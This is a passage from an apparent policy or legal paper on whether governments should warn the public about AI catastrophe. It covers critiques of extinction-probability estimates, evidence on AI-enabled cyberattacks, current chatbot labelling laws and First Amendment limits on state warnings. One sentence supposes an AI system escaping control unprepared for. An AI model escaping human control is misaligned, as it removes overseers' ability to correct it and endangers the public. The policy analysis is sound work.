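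Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject one of the six triggers almost entirely. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they examine three ways of estimating the chance of extinction. Forecasters cannot count past cases, because none is similar enough. They cannot calculate the chance from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, because no adequate theory exists. That leaves personal judgement, and a good record of forecasting elections does not show that someone can distinguish a 1 per cent chance of extinction from one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification than a guess.

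This is a serious objection to the expected-cost trigger, because the result in the middle row of the table changed when one set of guesses replaced another. But a legislature that discards the estimates still has to decide whether to warn. If it does nothing, it acts as though the probability were below the threshold, and it has no better evidence for that. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) favours measures that help whether the danger is large or small, such as stronger cyber defences and research that reduces the uncertainty. These would make a warning less necessary for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but would help less if a system escaped control in a way that nobody had prepared for.

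Events since 2025 partly support both sides. Evidence on cyberattacks grew quickly and arrived before any mass casualties, as those who wanted to wait could have hoped. But much of it came from accidents inside companies, and OpenAI missed several early signs of the largest one. How much evidence there is also depends on what developers choose to study. According to Reuters, Anthropic said publicly that safety work used about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research in one sample week of July 2026.

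### AI labels and warnings from the government

Most proposals for AI labels concern everyday harms. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, to disclose that the chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. A bill introduced in New York in 2025 would make generative AI systems display a notice that their answers may be inaccurate. The EU and several states require labels or hidden markers on some AI-generated images and video.

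None of these measures concerns catastrophe. That is understandable, because people can act on these notices. A user who reads that a chatbot makes mistakes can check its answer, and a parent who reads that an AI companion is unsuitable can delete it. The notices are also easier to defend in court than a catastrophe warning would be, because it is uncontroversial that a chatbot is not human, and developers already admit that their models make errors.

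The government could instead issue a catastrophe warning itself. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own statements, so officials could warn about any of the four hazards without first showing that scientists agree. They could also take as much space as they needed to explain the disagreement. A public campaign would reach voters, and people have more influence over AI policy as voters than as customers.

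A state could tax frontier AI developers to pay for a campaign warning of AI catastrophe. California used part of a cigarette tax for television advertisements that attacked the tobacco industry. Cigarette companies argued that this forced them to fund speech against themselves, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument in *R.J. Reynolds v. Shewry* (2004). A judge would, however, look more closely at a tax that seemed designed to punish companies for their views.

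If officials can choose when to warn the public, they can also choose to stay silent. A government that wants its country to lead in AI has a reason to play down the danger, and one that is hostile to a particular company has a reason to exaggerate it. A statute could limit this discretion by requiring a health or safety agency to publish a warning, with the panel's reasons and any dissent, whenever an independent panel grades a hazard as "possible" or higher. Under the grades proposed earlier, the agency would have to warn about every hazard except extinction, and it could explain why the panel had been unable to classify extinction.
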